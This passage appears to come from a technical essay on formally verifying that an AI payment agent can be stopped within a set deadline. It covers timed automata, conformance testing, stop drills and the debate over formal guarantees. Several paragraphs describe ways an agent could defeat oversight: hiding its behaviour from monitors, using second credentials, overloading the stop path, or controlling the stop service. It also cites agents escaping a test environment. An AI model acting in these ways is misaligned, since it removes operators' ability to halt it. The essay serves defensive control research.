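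Such a monitor can check deadlines because a single run is enough to show a violation. Like the observer automaton, it cannot check whether a halt remains possible, so if a stop button stops working after 90 s, the logs will not show the failure until somebody presses the button after that point.

Conformance testing fills part of this gap. The tester drives the real system through chosen sequences and checks that the model allows each output and its timing. For the payment system, a tester could start a harmless test misbehaviour just after a poll, wait 89 s after the alarm before issuing the stop, and compare the logs with the automata. Outputs that come too early also fail the test. A revocation after 0.6 s, for example, would contradict the model's lower limit of 1 s. It wouldn't endanger the 118 s bound, but it would show that someone has misunderstood the stop service.

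*Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins* (Naeem and Seceleanu, 2025) applies a related method to a neural network that predicts the behaviour of a wood-fired boiler. A program feeds the network's inputs and predictions into UPPAAL, where timed automata express the requirements they should meet. One requirement is that the boiler must not get cooler while the burner is below boiling point and getting hotter. The method found prediction errors without any knowledge of the network's internal workings. UPPAAL checks the recorded data exhaustively, but the conclusion covers only the inputs that someone chose to simulate.

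Stop drills test the people and the equipment together. They are most informative when something is already broken, because the deadline depends on the slow paths, and a drill in which everything works mainly tests the fast one. Staff could block the cloud service during a drill and time how long test payments continue to succeed. They could also let the login of the person responsible for stopping the agent expire, or ask that person to stop it from a phone.

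### From the verified model to the deployed agent

To conclude that the real payment agent will halt within 118 s, an engineer needs the proof about the model and four further premises:

- The model includes every action of the AI that could affect the result.
- The real delays stay within the model's limits.
- The stop path does not depend on the AI.
- The code refines the model, which means that the model can match every step the code takes, with the same timing.

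A theorem in *Almost ASAP Semantics* makes the premise about actions somewhat easier to satisfy. Under this theorem, a controller that keeps a modelled environment out of its bad states also does so for any environment that refines the model. If the modeller treats the agent as part of the environment, the model only has to allow everything the agent's neural network could do, without predicting what it will do. In the extreme case, the agent's automaton has one location and may send any request at any moment.

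With such an agent, the deadline of 103 s from the alarm still holds, because nothing after the alarm waits for the agent. The deadline of 118 s from onset does not hold, because it assumes that a poll always detects misbehaviour, and an agent that may do anything may also hide what it is doing. Justifying a deadline from onset therefore requires evidence, beyond timing measurements, of how well the monitor detects agents that try to conceal their behaviour. Even the deadline from the alarm assumes that the agent has no second set of credentials.

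The premise about delays also depends on the AI, because an agent that can overload the network, the cloud service or the person on duty can push a delay past its limit. Tests of the stop path should therefore run while an agent deliberately creates as much work for that path as its permissions allow.

The stop path's dependence on the AI is easy to overlook because the diagram often omits it. The agent may have administrator rights on the server that runs the stop service, or it may write the summary that the person reads before deciding. The monitor may be a copy of the same language model. In the robot laboratory, Bajrami and colleagues track the robot's position with ultrasonic beacons so that the boundary of its workspace can be enforced without the language model. The payment company could similarly keep the revocation list on a system that the agent cannot log in to or change.

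The stop service can be a short program, perhaps generated from the verified model. Unlike such a program, a large neural network cannot be shown to refine a useful automaton, so the model has to leave the network's behavior unrestricted.

Refinement usually removes runs, so it preserves the deadline but not the claim that a halt remains possible. For example, software that never displays the stop button refines a model in which the person may press it or not. That claim therefore has to be tested again on the real system.

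### The dispute over formal guarantees

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a broader argument against drawing conclusions about the world from proofs about a model. A proof deals with symbols and rules, but physics, chemistry and biology offer no complete set of rules for the situations in which a powerful AI could do harm, and nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to apply such rules. Dickson expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods.

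Dalrymple and colleagues claim guarantees only relative to a world model, not certainty about the world. The model can be imprecise, as long as the behaviours it allows include what really happens.

This answers much of the objection for the payment agent. Its harmful actions all pass through one system that ordinary software controls, the relevant period lasts two minutes, and engineers can measure each step. They can show that a server refuses requests with revoked credentials without a theory of the agent's mind or of the economy.

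The answer is weaker for an agent that can write software for others to run, send messages to the public or design molecules. A model broad enough to include everything such outputs might cause would allow almost anything, so the verifier could prove nothing useful about it. A narrower model would leave out the routes people worry about. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 supports Dickson. If the model of that environment had included no route to the internet, the proof would have been valid for the model, but its conclusion would have been false for the real environment.

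Developments since 2024 have made proofs easier to obtain but have not settled this. Language models can now build UPPAAL models and correct them when a check fails, as the sessions at Aalborg showed. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity brings formal methods to a field where much of the world model is other software, which is easier to describe exactly than a human body or an ecosystem. The list of actions that the model allows the AI is still the hardest part to justify. A language model could help by attacking a copy of the system and reporting every action it finds that is missing from the list, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that the list is complete.
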